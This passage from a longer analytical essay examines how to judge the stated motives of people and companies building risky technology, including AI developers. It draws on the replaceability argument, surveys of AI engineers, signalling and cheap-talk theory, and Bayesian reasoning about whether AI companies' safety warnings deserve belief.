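If someone exactly like her is certain to take the job when she refuses, refusing changes nothing. Suppose instead that she would do 10 units of harm and a less careful substitute would do 15. If the chance of a substitute is 90%, refusing leads to an expected harm of 13.5, so it is better for her to take the job. If the chance is 60%, refusing leads to an expected harm of 9, so she should refuse.

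The argument therefore works only if there is a real substitute, and it justifies taking the job as an improvement only if that substitute would be worse. The earlier wage example with ten workers suggests that a replacement would be more scrupulous, although people often assume the opposite. At a wage of 140, the employer has already hired the five who mind the work least. If one of them quits on principle, nobody else will take the job for 140. The employer can find a replacement at 150, but that person will mind the work more than any of the five did. Actual substitutes can be worse in other ways, such as being less skilled. And if many equally indifferent people would take the job, refusing it achieves little.

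"Somebody else would have" can be true even if that person would have needed another ten years. Where talent is scarce, as it was in Hinton's field for much of his career, a gifted person who stays may make a technology arrive considerably sooner. The lost years could be valuable if governments need them to prepare.

People can also easily misjudge who would build the technology if they didn't. The Manhattan Project's physicists had good reason to fear a Nazi bomb, which would have been much worse than an American one. But Germany had given up on a bomb in 1942, more than two years before Joseph Rotblat, one of the project's physicists, learned of it. For most of the project, the rival bomb program they feared did not exist.

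### The careful developer

In the AI version of the argument, careful developers should lead because others will build the technology anyway. Dario Amodei's worry about leaving AI to authoritarian powers is one form of it. The argument is about companies, and it is now fairly easy to show that a company has substitutes. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and others would continue. This would have been harder to show when only a few laboratories were trying, and it is harder to show for a researcher with rare skills than for a company's hundredth programmer.

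The effect on the race is harder to judge. Suppose a reckless company will build the technology with a 15% chance of disaster if the careful company stays out. The careful company would build it with a 10% chance of disaster, and if it enters, it has a 40% chance of getting there first. Entering then lowers the overall risk to 13%. But another competitor may also make every company hurry and test less. If that adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 16%, and entering has made disaster more likely.

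Nobody has reliable numbers for this calculation. But Amodei agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, so he has to count the added danger from his own company's entry. He can reply that the race would have been nearly as fast without Anthropic, or that a careful leader can persuade the others to slow down. People outside the company can examine both claims.

It is harder to know which developer is the careful one. Every company that sees itself as the most careful will conclude that it should enter, and most of them will be wrong about being the most careful. Babcock's students all read the same file, and each thought their own side had the stronger case. A developer comparing its safety work with a rival's knows its own work in much more detail and has a large interest in the result. The students who knew about the bias thought it applied to their opponents, so a developer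 may sincerely overrate itself even if it knows all about motivated reasoning.

### When the stated reason no longer holds

One practical way to test a stated motive, without reading anyone's mind, is to see whether the person changes course when the reason no longer holds. Rotblat did, though slowly. Companies face similar tests, for instance when they change an arrangement they had offered as grounds for trust, as OpenAI did when it stopped being purely a non-profit.

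Someone who fails this test has not necessarily lied. Feynman hadn't, and colleagues who stayed on because of the war with Japan had an honest new reason. Staying becomes more suspicious if the person finds a new reason to carry on each time an old one fails. People who leave can also lose a career or a visa, so staying may reflect fear more than enthusiasm.

The replaceability argument is hard to test this way, because a possible competitor can nearly always be found. A developer that relies on it would have to say what would show that the competition had gone away. One possible answer comes from Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits on AI. If the other leading developers accepted a limit and outsiders could verify their compliance, "others will build it anyway" would lose most of its force. A developer that had given this as its reason should then be willing to stop at the limit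 too.

People can also apply the test to themselves, and it works best if they write down the answer early. The engineer who joined the facial-recognition firm to help find missing children could have written down on her first day how many children she expected the software to find in two years, and which customers would make her leave. She might still explain away what she wrote, but she would have a record of her original view.

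## What researchers say when asked, and how the question changes the answer

Few people write down their reasons for taking a job at the time, so most of what outsiders know about builders' motives comes from later surveys and interviews. How much the answers reveal depends on how the question was asked and who replied.

### One survey, two top answers

For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in spring 2020 to ask how they felt about working on AI projects for the Department of Defense. The title quotes one reason respondents gave for doing such work and one for refusing it. Of the 160 people who replied, most were neutral or positive about the work and fewer than a quarter were negative, which was less opposition than the protests at Google two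 years earlier might have suggested.

The researchers asked respondents for the most convincing reason to work on a Pentagon AI project. Answering in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. The researchers then showed them a list of benefits and asked which they found "personally compelling". The 78 people who answered chose interesting problems most often. A smaller majority chose access to unique resources, and just under half chose civic duty.

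Aiken and colleagues suggest two explanations. The list may have offered too few ways of doing good, since it left out advancing science, which some people had written about. Or people may think of doing good first, then find other benefits more compelling when reminded of them.

The wording may also have affected the answers. An engineer could take the most "convincing" reason to mean the one she would use to persuade a doubtful colleague, while a "personally compelling" benefit has to appeal to her. She could honestly answer "national defence" to the first question and "interesting problems" to the second.

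Both methods produced much the same reasons against the work. Answering in their own words, 59% of respondents mentioned causing harm, and the most popular choice from the list was discomfort with how the department might use the work. So changing the format doesn't always change the answer. But avoiding harm is also the reason for turning down a job that reflects best on people, and they might give it in either format even if paperwork alone would have put them off.

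Every reason people gave in their own words for doing the work concerned either doing good or research opportunities. Nobody seems to have mentioned a higher salary, and one person listed lower pay as a drawback. Pay may still matter to these engineers, because the question was about a project, and an employee may earn the same whichever project she joins.

### Changing the project instead of the question

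Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which respondents didn't have to explain their answers. Each read about one of five invented contracts that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. One contract was for machine learning to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, and 18 of the 21 people who read about it (86%) were willing. Another was for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, and 8 of 19 (42%) were willing.

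In groups this small, one person changes the result by about five percentage points, but the gap is still too large to be explained by a few unusual people. Eighty-one percent were willing to work on a version of the weather project with American allies. Each person saw only one contract, so nobody could adjust an answer to look consistent.

The experiment suggests that purpose matters to many AI engineers, but the contracts also involved different technical problems. Someone who cared nothing about disaster relief might still prefer forecasting storms to building headsets. A better test would describe the same forecasting software twice, once for planning relief flights and once for planning air strikes.

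People were also keener on the humanitarian projects than on a contract to improve the department's office systems, which would not harm anyone on a battlefield. The chance to help may have attracted them, whereas the Zurich students were no more attracted to beneficial work than to neutral work. But office software may also have sounded dull.

What researchers say about other people's military work depends heavily on the particular use. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. A single question about "military AI" would have hidden this difference, because each respondent would have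 had to guess which use it meant.

In the same survey, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. They were predicting what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them. When Google took on Project Maven, thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and several resigned. Maven's software for drone footage wasn't an autonomous weapon, so the cases aren't the same, but far more employees signed the letter than left.

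People answered the two surveys in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the percentages may be a poor guide to what AI engineers think today. The surveys still show how an answer changes with the question or the project.

### Who replies, and who is asking

Aiken and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. Their respondents resembled the people they had contacted in where they worked and how large their employers were. Removing references to defence and security from some invitations made no clear difference to how many people replied, which suggests that the subject didn't put most people off. The 96% who didn't reply may still have had different opinions from those who did.

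Who asks can matter as much, as a survey of Russian scientists illustrates. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments worried that weapons experts would sell their skills abroad, so they funded grants to keep scientists employed at home. Ball and Gerber (2005) reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that one fifth of the scientists they surveyed would still consider working in a "rogue" state.

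*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, describes a survey of over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Of those surveyed, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

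She may have been right, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The scientists who won grants may have had the best prospects in Russia, and so less reason to leave anyway. Comparing them with the scientists who had applied and been turned down, about 12% of the sample, would have been more informative, because both groups had wanted grants. The 25% figure combines the rejected applicants with people who had never applied.

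The survey evaluated grants from the same American programme that funded it. If respondents knew this, those living on Western money had a reason to give a reassuring answer. The Ministry of Atomic Energy also refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed some of the people Western governments presumably worried about most.

Some scientists may have been reluctant to admit that they would work for North Korea, which would make 21% too low. But the 21% were only willing to consider moving, and the share who would have gone was probably much smaller. The scientists generally expressed a strong sense of moral responsibility for how others used their research. Those who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go than the rest.

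### Explaining a secret programme after it ended

An interviewer can ask follow-up questions and compare what different people remember. Gusterson did this at Livermore while the bomb designers were still at work and proud of it. In South Africa, researchers had to question weapons scientists after their programme had become a scandal.

In 1981 South Africa's apartheid-era military began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast. Its scientists worked at front companies and developed, among other things, poisons for assassinating the government's opponents. Gould and Folb, who had both worked on the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's investigation of abuses committed under apartheid, gave an early account in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000).

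*South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, Gould's doctoral thesis (2005), draws on more than fifty interviews. Gould spoke to many of the scientists repeatedly over five years and sent them her notes to check. She found that their memories were "tainted by the desire to present themselves in a particular light", so she compared their accounts with each other, with military documents and with evidence from a criminal trial.

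The documents had their own slant. Officers wrote the meeting minutes largely to show that they had the money under control. Many reports were vague, probably so that writer and reader could later deny knowing the details. Gould could still use the documents to establish much of what the laboratories had done, but they were less useful for explaining why individual scientists had done it.

According to Gould, nobody forced the scientists to join. They came for the salaries and working conditions, out of curiosity, or because they were bored or frustrated in their previous jobs. Most sympathised with the government and accepted that the country was under threat. Looking back, "they saw themselves as idealists", though some conceded that their idealism might have been misguided. Gould doesn't say how many scientists gave each reason. The idealism may have been real at the time, or they may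 have come to emphasise it once they had to account for making poisons.

Some researchers told Gould they had seen the work as a temporary job that would pay well or help their careers. One junior scientist had genetically modified a bacterium to produce a toxin. He knew the military might use it, but was confident he could stop his managers from demanding large amounts. Gould thinks his confidence was probably naive.

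The quality of the research is a rough check on whether curiosity motivated the scientists. Gould judges the programme almost worthless as science, with no normal exchange of ideas and hardly anything to publish, yet accomplished scientists stayed for years. Curiosity may have helped to bring them in, but it explains less convincingly why they stayed, unless they found the work more interesting than she did.

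A witness can have selfish reasons for talking and still be useful. Jan Lourens, who had designed poison devices he called "applicators", applied to the commission for amnesty. Gould thinks he was protecting himself as much as seeking forgiveness, because he knew the secret would come out and he might then face charges or be unable to find work. But Lourens also named his colleagues and explained how the programme was organised, which allowed investigators to start unravelling it.

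### Interest for oneself, money for other people

*On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) describes a 1995 survey in which a test-preparation company asked 486 people who hoped to become lawyers about their motives. 64% said they were drawn to the law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were in it for the money. If these applicants were typical, they were wrong about their own motives, their peers' motives, or both.

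Heath calls this the extrinsic incentives bias, the tendency to think that rewards such as pay and job security matter more to others than to oneself. He tested it with 74 business students in Chicago. They ranked eight motives for themselves, then predicted how several groups, including customer-service staff at Citibank, would rank them. He promised $10 to anyone whose predictions were accurate enough.

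Only 22% of the students ranked an outside reward, such as pay, benefits or praise from a manager, first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the customer-service staff would rank one first. They expected the staff to put pay first and job security second. The staff ranked developing their skills first and pay seventh. About half the students thought they had won the $10, but only 12% had. If they had all assumed that other people shared their own motives, 62% would have won.

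Vanity doesn't fully explain this bias. In a second study, Heath had students rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained after he allowed for their ratings. He suggests that it arises partly because outsiders can see a salary more easily than interest in the work. The person doing the job also gets used to the salary and stops noticing it.

In a third study, students read about a classmate's previous job and predicted what would motivate that person. Students who found the job appealing showed almost no bias, while those who didn't showed a clear bias. A critic who would hate to work at an AI company may therefore be too quick to conclude that its staff work there for the money.

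But Heath judged the predictions against what people said about themselves. If the Citibank staff cared more about pay than they admitted, the students were less wrong than they seemed. People have reasons to understate how much they care about money. A job applicant who says she wants the salary may well lose the job to one who says she loves the work.

The 2020 survey gives other reasons to be careful with what people say about themselves. Almost everyone agreed that they regularly thought about the potential consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 17% always knew who was funding their projects, and most usually didn't know. An engineer who doesn't know who the customer is will miss some important consequences, even if she thinks hard about them.

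More than three quarters of respondents also trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. The respondents worked for such companies, so many of them trusted a firm that their peers elsewhere might not. They may have had good reasons, since they knew their own employer best. They may also have pictured the worst firm when asked about the industry. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers trusted Facebook far less than Google or Microsoft.

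Builders are likely to make their motives sound too noble, and observers are likely to make them sound too mercenary. Averaging the two accounts won't give the right answer, because nobody knows how large either bias is. Choices involving real money provide some check. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish, so at least some scientists who say they care about research mean it. But most of the Zurich students agreed to do harmful work when it paid enough, so money can also sway people who have scruples.

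### Opinions about danger, by job

Surveys can also compare what people in different jobs believe about the technology itself. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. The experts rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average rating.

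| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were much more worried than the others. The difference between industry and academia is small and could easily be due to chance, since the industry averages appear to come from only 14 people. It is therefore weak evidence that a job in industry makes people complacent. People in industry were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

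The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but the safety researchers' averages seem to come from just seven people. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through one AI safety fellowship, which also paid for the survey. People who apply for such a fellowship are probably already worried about AI. Once they have made a career of AI safety, they also have a professional interest in the danger being real, so motivated reasoning could affect them as much as anyone at an AI company.

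Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Participants who were less familiar with ideas from safety research tended to worry less, though the link was weak. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field had the participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One short passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism.

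A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Babcock and her colleagues could randomly assign students to be plaintiffs or defendants, but nobody can randomly assign people to careers. The next best method would be to survey doctoral students before they look for jobs and again two years later. If those who joined AI companies were already less worried than their classmates in the first survey, sorting would explain at least part of the gap. If the two groups started out equally worried and diverged later, the jobs would be the more likely cause.

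### What the answers can rank

Surveys are fairly good at ranking projects by how willing people are to work on them. When similar people read about different contracts and far more of them accept one than another, the difference is informative even if everyone exaggerates their scruples a little. Interviews are better at finding motives that survey designers wouldn't think to list, such as boredom with a previous job.

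Neither method ranks the strength of motives well. The 65% who named doing good and the 40% who named research opportunities overlap, and the figures count how many people mentioned a reason, not how much it mattered to them. Suppose ten engineers choose the benefits of their job from a list. All ten choose interesting problems, and four choose pay. If their employer cut pay by a fifth, four would leave, but if it moved them all to a duller project, only one would. The survey makes interest look more important than pay, although the pay cut would make more of them leave.

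Researchers could get a better idea of engineers' motives by asking them to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, customer and technical problem. If an engineer picks a hospital over an army at the same salary but switches when the army offers $50,000 more, researchers could roughly estimate how much pay she would give up to work for the hospital. She might choose differently if the jobs were real.

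## What a stated motive is worth as evidence

When an engineer says in a survey that she wants AI to benefit people, how far we should believe her depends partly on how likely she would be to say so if it weren't true. If almost anyone in her position would say the same, her answer is very weak evidence of her motives.

### Two hundred executives

Imagine 200 heads of AI companies. Half are sincere, meaning that concern for safety affects what they do, and half talk about safety only because it is useful. The numbers here and below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

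Suppose 90 of 100 sincere executives announce that they are building AI to make it safe, and 80 of 100 insincere executives announce the same. Someone who hears one of these announcements has a 90 in 170 chance, or about 53%, of listening to a sincere executive, up from 50% before the announcement.

Suppose also that 30 of the sincere executives, but only 3 of the insincere ones, do something expensive for the sake of safety, such as giving up a large block of equity. An executive who does this then has a 30 in 33 chance, or about 91%, of being sincere.

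Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The announcement's ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. The expensive act's ratio is 30 divided by 3, or 10, which turns even odds into ten to one. The same calculation applies to what an executive fails to do.

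| What the listener learns | Sincere | Insincere | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the announcement | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Doesn't make it | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Performs the expensive act | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| Doesn't perform it | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% |

Making the announcement barely helps executives, but leaving it out hurts them a good deal, so even an honest company has a reason to keep publishing statements that persuade nobody. It would also be unfair to conclude much about an executive who makes no sacrifice, because most sincere executives in this example don't make one either.

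Two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about whether the executive is sincere, because they started with different beliefs. A suspicious listener who thinks that only 10% of executives are sincere should move to 11% after the announcement and to 53% after the expensive act.

Repeating a stated motive adds little evidence that it is sincere, because an executive who is willing to say something insincerely once will probably say it ten times. If ten speeches counted as ten separate pieces of evidence, they would raise the chance of sincerity from 50% to 76%, but the last nine add almost no evidence beyond the first.

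The example leaves out people who have deceived themselves. An executive may sincerely believe that she is in the business for safety and still choose the profitable option whenever the two conflict. She will make the announcement as readily as anyone, but she is much less likely to perform the expensive act. Expensive acts can therefore help distinguish her from someone who is motivated by safety, which checking for lies cannot do because both believe what they say.

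### When talk can be believed

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does the speaker no harm in itself, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, because listeners act on them and a speaker may end up worse off if listeners act on something false.

In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One job suits an able person, and the other suits a less able person, because an able one would get bored and do it badly. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can simply ask her.

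Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor Sally's work. She will want that job whatever her ability, so she will say she is able, and Rayco learns nothing from asking. This also hurts Sally if she is able, because she can't show by talking that she is telling the truth.

Most safety statements resemble the second case, because careful and careless AI companies both want the public to think they are careful. But some of what a company says resembles the first. If it warns a customer that a model makes errors in medical records, and a disaster would badly hurt both of them, the customer can reasonably believe the warning.

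Between these extremes, the speaker and listener share some interests but not others. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker can then convey information only roughly, in effect reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist and supplied a correct one.

A simple version of the model shows why rough statements can be informative even when exact ones aren't. Suppose that an AI company knows how dangerous its next system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the public considers every value equally likely. The company wants the public to believe that the danger is 10 points higher than it is, and the public knows this. If the public took exact numbers at face value, the company would add 10. If the public subtracted 10 to correct for this, the company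 would add 20, and so on, until the public could learn nothing from exact numbers.

The company can still honestly call any danger below 30 "low" and any danger above 30 "high". The public will then estimate the danger as 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the true danger is 20, the company would like the public to believe 30. Saying "low" leaves the public's estimate 15 points from that target and saying "high" leaves it 35 points away, so the company tells the truth. The boundary is at 30 because there the company would like the public to believe 40, and either word leaves the estimate 25 points away.

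If the company wanted to exaggerate by 5 points instead of 10, it could use three words honestly, but if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, a listener could learn nothing from what it said. Sobel and Crawford found that, in general, talk is more informative when the two sides' goals are closer. So if an executive estimates the risk of catastrophe at 12%, a listener who can't check the estimate might do better to hear it as "not negligible".

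The model assumes that the public knows which way the company wants to exaggerate and by how much, and that speakers lie whenever it pays. Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less than such theories predict. In the Zurich experiment on immoral work, most participants also told the truth about a die roll even when lying would have earned them money. So the theory probably makes talk look less trustworthy than it is, at least between individuals. It is harder to say whether this applies to a statement that a company's lawyers and publicists have edited.

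Outsiders can check some statements, so those statements are not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. Silence is then suspicious, so if a developer could easily publish the result of a standard safety test but doesn't, readers may reasonably guess that the result was bad. That guess is justified only if readers know that the developer ran the test.

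### What makes an act convincing

A costly signal is an act that is much harder for an insincere person to perform than for a sincere one. Spence developed the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) to explain how employers learn anything from a job applicant's education.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is harder for the less productive workers. Each unit costs them 1 and the others a half, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money.

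Suppose the employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 she would earn, so she skips college. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, so she goes. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be right, although college taught them nothing useful.

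The standard has to fall between 1 and 2 units for this to work. If it were 0.8, everybody would meet it, and if it were 2.5, nobody would. More generally, an impostor must lose more by sending the signal than she could gain by passing as sincere. As the reward for looking sincere grows, so must the sacrifice the signal requires. If a reputation for safety brings a company billions of dollars in sales and makes recruitment easier, an insincere company can easily afford to donate a few million to safety research.

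An expensive act is evidence that a company cares about safety only if a careless company would be less willing to do it. A $50 million advertising campaign about safety is weak evidence, because a careless company can buy the same campaign for the same price. Delaying a profitable model to run more tests can be better evidence, because a company that cares about the danger gets something it wants in return for the lost sales, while a careless one gets only publicity. But a company whose model isn't ready can also announce a delay "for safety", and it loses no extra sales by doing so.

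Spence also points out that a signal can be informative about one trait and useless for judging another. An executive who works 90 hours a week and sleeps at the office shows dedication, but someone devoted to winning the race would do the same. The Livermore bomb designers who slept on cots before a nuclear test could have been motivated by deterrence, curiosity or their careers.

An act can be a signal even if the person doesn't intend it as one. Someone who studies because she enjoys it may still reveal her ability to an employer. Similarly, an engineer who quietly turns down a better-paid job may be more convincing than one who does it to make a point.

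A company that makes claims often can also become believable by building a reputation for accuracy. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to do this, but he notes that a frequent speaker might build one by reporting honestly now. An AI company could do so because it publishes many claims about its models. But a careless company may also be accurate about small things for years so that people will believe it about something large. And a good record on claims that outsiders can check within months, such as benchmark scores, is weaker evidence for claims whose truth may not emerge for decades.

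### Why pay obscures good motives

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, study what observers can learn from a good deed when the person doing it is also rewarded. In their model, people may act because they care about the cause, want the reward, or want others to think well of them. An observer sees only the act, which reflects all three motives added together.

Suppose that an engineer works unusually hard on AI safety. If she receives nothing for it and reputation matters equally to everyone, her effort is good evidence that she cares. Once she earns money for each extra hour, she may instead be someone who especially likes money. In the simplest version of the model, the share of her unusual effort that an observer should credit to public spirit is

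1 / (1 + y²s²)

Here y is the rate of reward, and s is how much people differ in their love of money compared with how much they differ in public spirit. If people differ equally in both, s is 1, and an observer attributes all of the unusual effort to public spirit when there is no reward. That share falls to a half with a reward of 1, a fifth with 2 and a tenth with 3. The engineer's concern for safety may be the same in every case, with higher pay only making it harder to see.

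This can also change behaviour, because people who want others to know they are generous lose a way of showing it. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme.

| | Women who joined | Men who joined |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| Payment of about $7 | 30% | 37% |
| Payment that they could pass on to charity | 53% | 33% |

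The payment drove away many of the women, but they came back when they could give it to a cancer charity. The rise among men could be due to chance. Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference by supposing that appearing caring matters more to women. That fits the pattern, although the experiment didn't measure it.

Publicity has a similar effect to money. If people differ in how much they care about their image, a widely reported good deed may come from generosity or from wanting admiration. Anonymous donations are rare, usually less than 1% of the total, and people admire them most. Conspicuously refusing a reward can raise the same suspicion, and Bénabou and Tirole suggest this may stop some people from refusing rewards.

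These results fit AI companies well, because their employees earn a lot and the press follows what their founders do. Even if all of these people cared deeply about safety, an outsider would have trouble seeing it in their decision to take the job, so failing to see it is no reason to conclude that they are greedy.

What someone's pay suggests about their motives depends on what else they could earn. Bénabou and Tirole argue that an activity starts to look greedy when it pays more than the person's time is worth, which may be a large sum. By that measure, a researcher who earns $600,000 at one AI company but could earn $1 million at another is making a sacrifice.

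The model also applies to how people judge their own motives. They tend to remember what they did better than why they did it, so they infer their motives partly from their actions. An engineer who looks back on ten well-paid years of safety work may find it nearly as hard as an outsider would to tell whether she would have done it for less pay.

### A sincere speaker can be wrong

So far the question has been whether a speaker means what she says. But a warning that AI could kill people is also a claim about AI, and her motives don't determine whether that claim is true.

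The genetic fallacy is judging a belief only by its origin. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and its scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer. When other countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history. Smoking causes cancer regardless of who discovered it, and the industry had an obvious interest in changing the subject.

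Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, shows that judging a position by the motive behind it can be a mistake whether the motive is bad or good. A politician who supports a position on gun control only because of a poll may still be right. If she supports it even though it loses her donations, people may admire her courage, but that doesn't make the position right. The same applies to someone who resigns from an AI company in protest. Her resignation may be excellent evidence that she is afraid, but she could still be mistaken about the danger.

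Klement also argues that the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. If someone with good eyesight says there is a cat on the mat in front of her, the way she formed the belief makes it likely to be true. It is harder to argue that a belief is false because of its origin. Wishful thinking and a toy that gives random answers are unreliable sources, but such sources are often right by luck. To conclude that a belief is probably false, one would need its source to be wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable", and they are rare.

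A financial interest can be a good reason to give testimony less weight, but it is seldom a reason to believe the opposite. How much it matters depends on whether anyone can check the claim. If a company publishes the data and code behind a safety test, another laboratory can repeat the test, and the company's motives hardly matter. But if the company says only that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly, outsiders have to rely on its word, so they have good reason to ask what it gains from being believed.

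### A warning from an interested company

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is real. If it is real, there is an 80% chance that a company would warn about it. If it isn't, there is still a 60% chance that the company would warn, because it has something to gain from warnings or its staff are inclined to worry.

In 100 such situations, the danger is real in 20, and the company warns in 16 of them. It also warns in 48 of the other 80. The danger is real in 16 of the 64 cases with a warning, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 25%.

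If the company would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real, a warning should leave the estimate at 20%, not reduce it to zero. A warning should lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real, and it is difficult to think of a company like that.

This calculation doesn't depend on sincerity. An honest company that worries about everything would have the same 0.6 as a cynical one that warns for attention. This limits one common defence of AI leaders. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that these leaders were warning about AI before they ran AI companies, and many before they had any job in the field. That is good evidence that they didn't invent the warnings to sell shares. But if they would have given the warnings whatever their companies had found, the warnings are weak evidence about today's models.

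Alexander's stronger argument for taking the danger seriously is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These researchers may be wrong, and some have careers that benefit from interest in AI, but owning company shares can't explain most of their answers.

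### Admissions that cost the speaker

Courts have long had to decide when to believe people they can't question. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that what it says is true. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, from the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows an exception when the witness is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to his money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

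A statement that damages the speaker is good evidence of what the speaker believes, because people are much more likely to make such a statement if they think it is true than if they think it is false.

A drugs case shows how easily listeners can stretch the exception too far. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted he was transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. He also described a Cuban supplier and a delivery to a dumpster, but soon took back parts of that story. When Harris refused to testify, the trial judge let an agent repeat what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

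In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a self-serving claim gains no credibility from appearing beside a damaging one, and observed that an effective liar will "mix falsehood with truth". A suspect named Harris had admitted knowing about some cocaine and said it belonged to Williamson. The admission was believable because it hurt Harris, but his claim about Williamson didn't hurt him and might have earned him a shorter sentence. The Court set aside the appeal court's decision upholding Williamson's conviction and sent the case back.

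Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the nine justices, went further. She thought Harris's whole account, including the parts that seemed to damage him, served to shift the blame to someone else. The police had already found the drugs, so he gave up very little by admitting he was involved.

Statements by AI companies need the same care. Suppose an executive says, "Our technology could be catastrophic, so careful companies like ours need to stay ahead." The first half perhaps deserves extra weight because it might damage the company. But any AI company would like people to believe the second half, and the first half doesn't support it. When Dario Amodei accused the AI industry of lying about the risks, the accusation would have hurt Anthropic if listeners applied it to Anthropic, and helped if they applied it only to competitors. Ginsburg's point also matters here, because a company loses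 little by admitting a fault that journalists have already found.

The rule also tests only what the speaker believes. Harris was well placed to know what was in the trunk. The head of an AI company knows more than most people about current models, but nobody is as well placed to know what AI will do in ten years.

### Which way the interest points

AI companies' warnings are harder to weigh because it is unclear whether they hurt the companies giving them. In September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked what the companies had to gain, and people have given conflicting answers. Warnings may frighten customers and invite regulation, or they may advertise the technology's power, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

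Investors' reactions are no easier to predict. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch, notes that a serious risk would traditionally lower a company's value. One editor thought investors in AI might now pay more for a model that seemed dangerous, because it must also be capable. She didn't think all of the AI companies' warnings were planned as marketing. Another thought the incidents companies had recently disclosed looked more like signs that the companies didn't fully control their models than like publicity.

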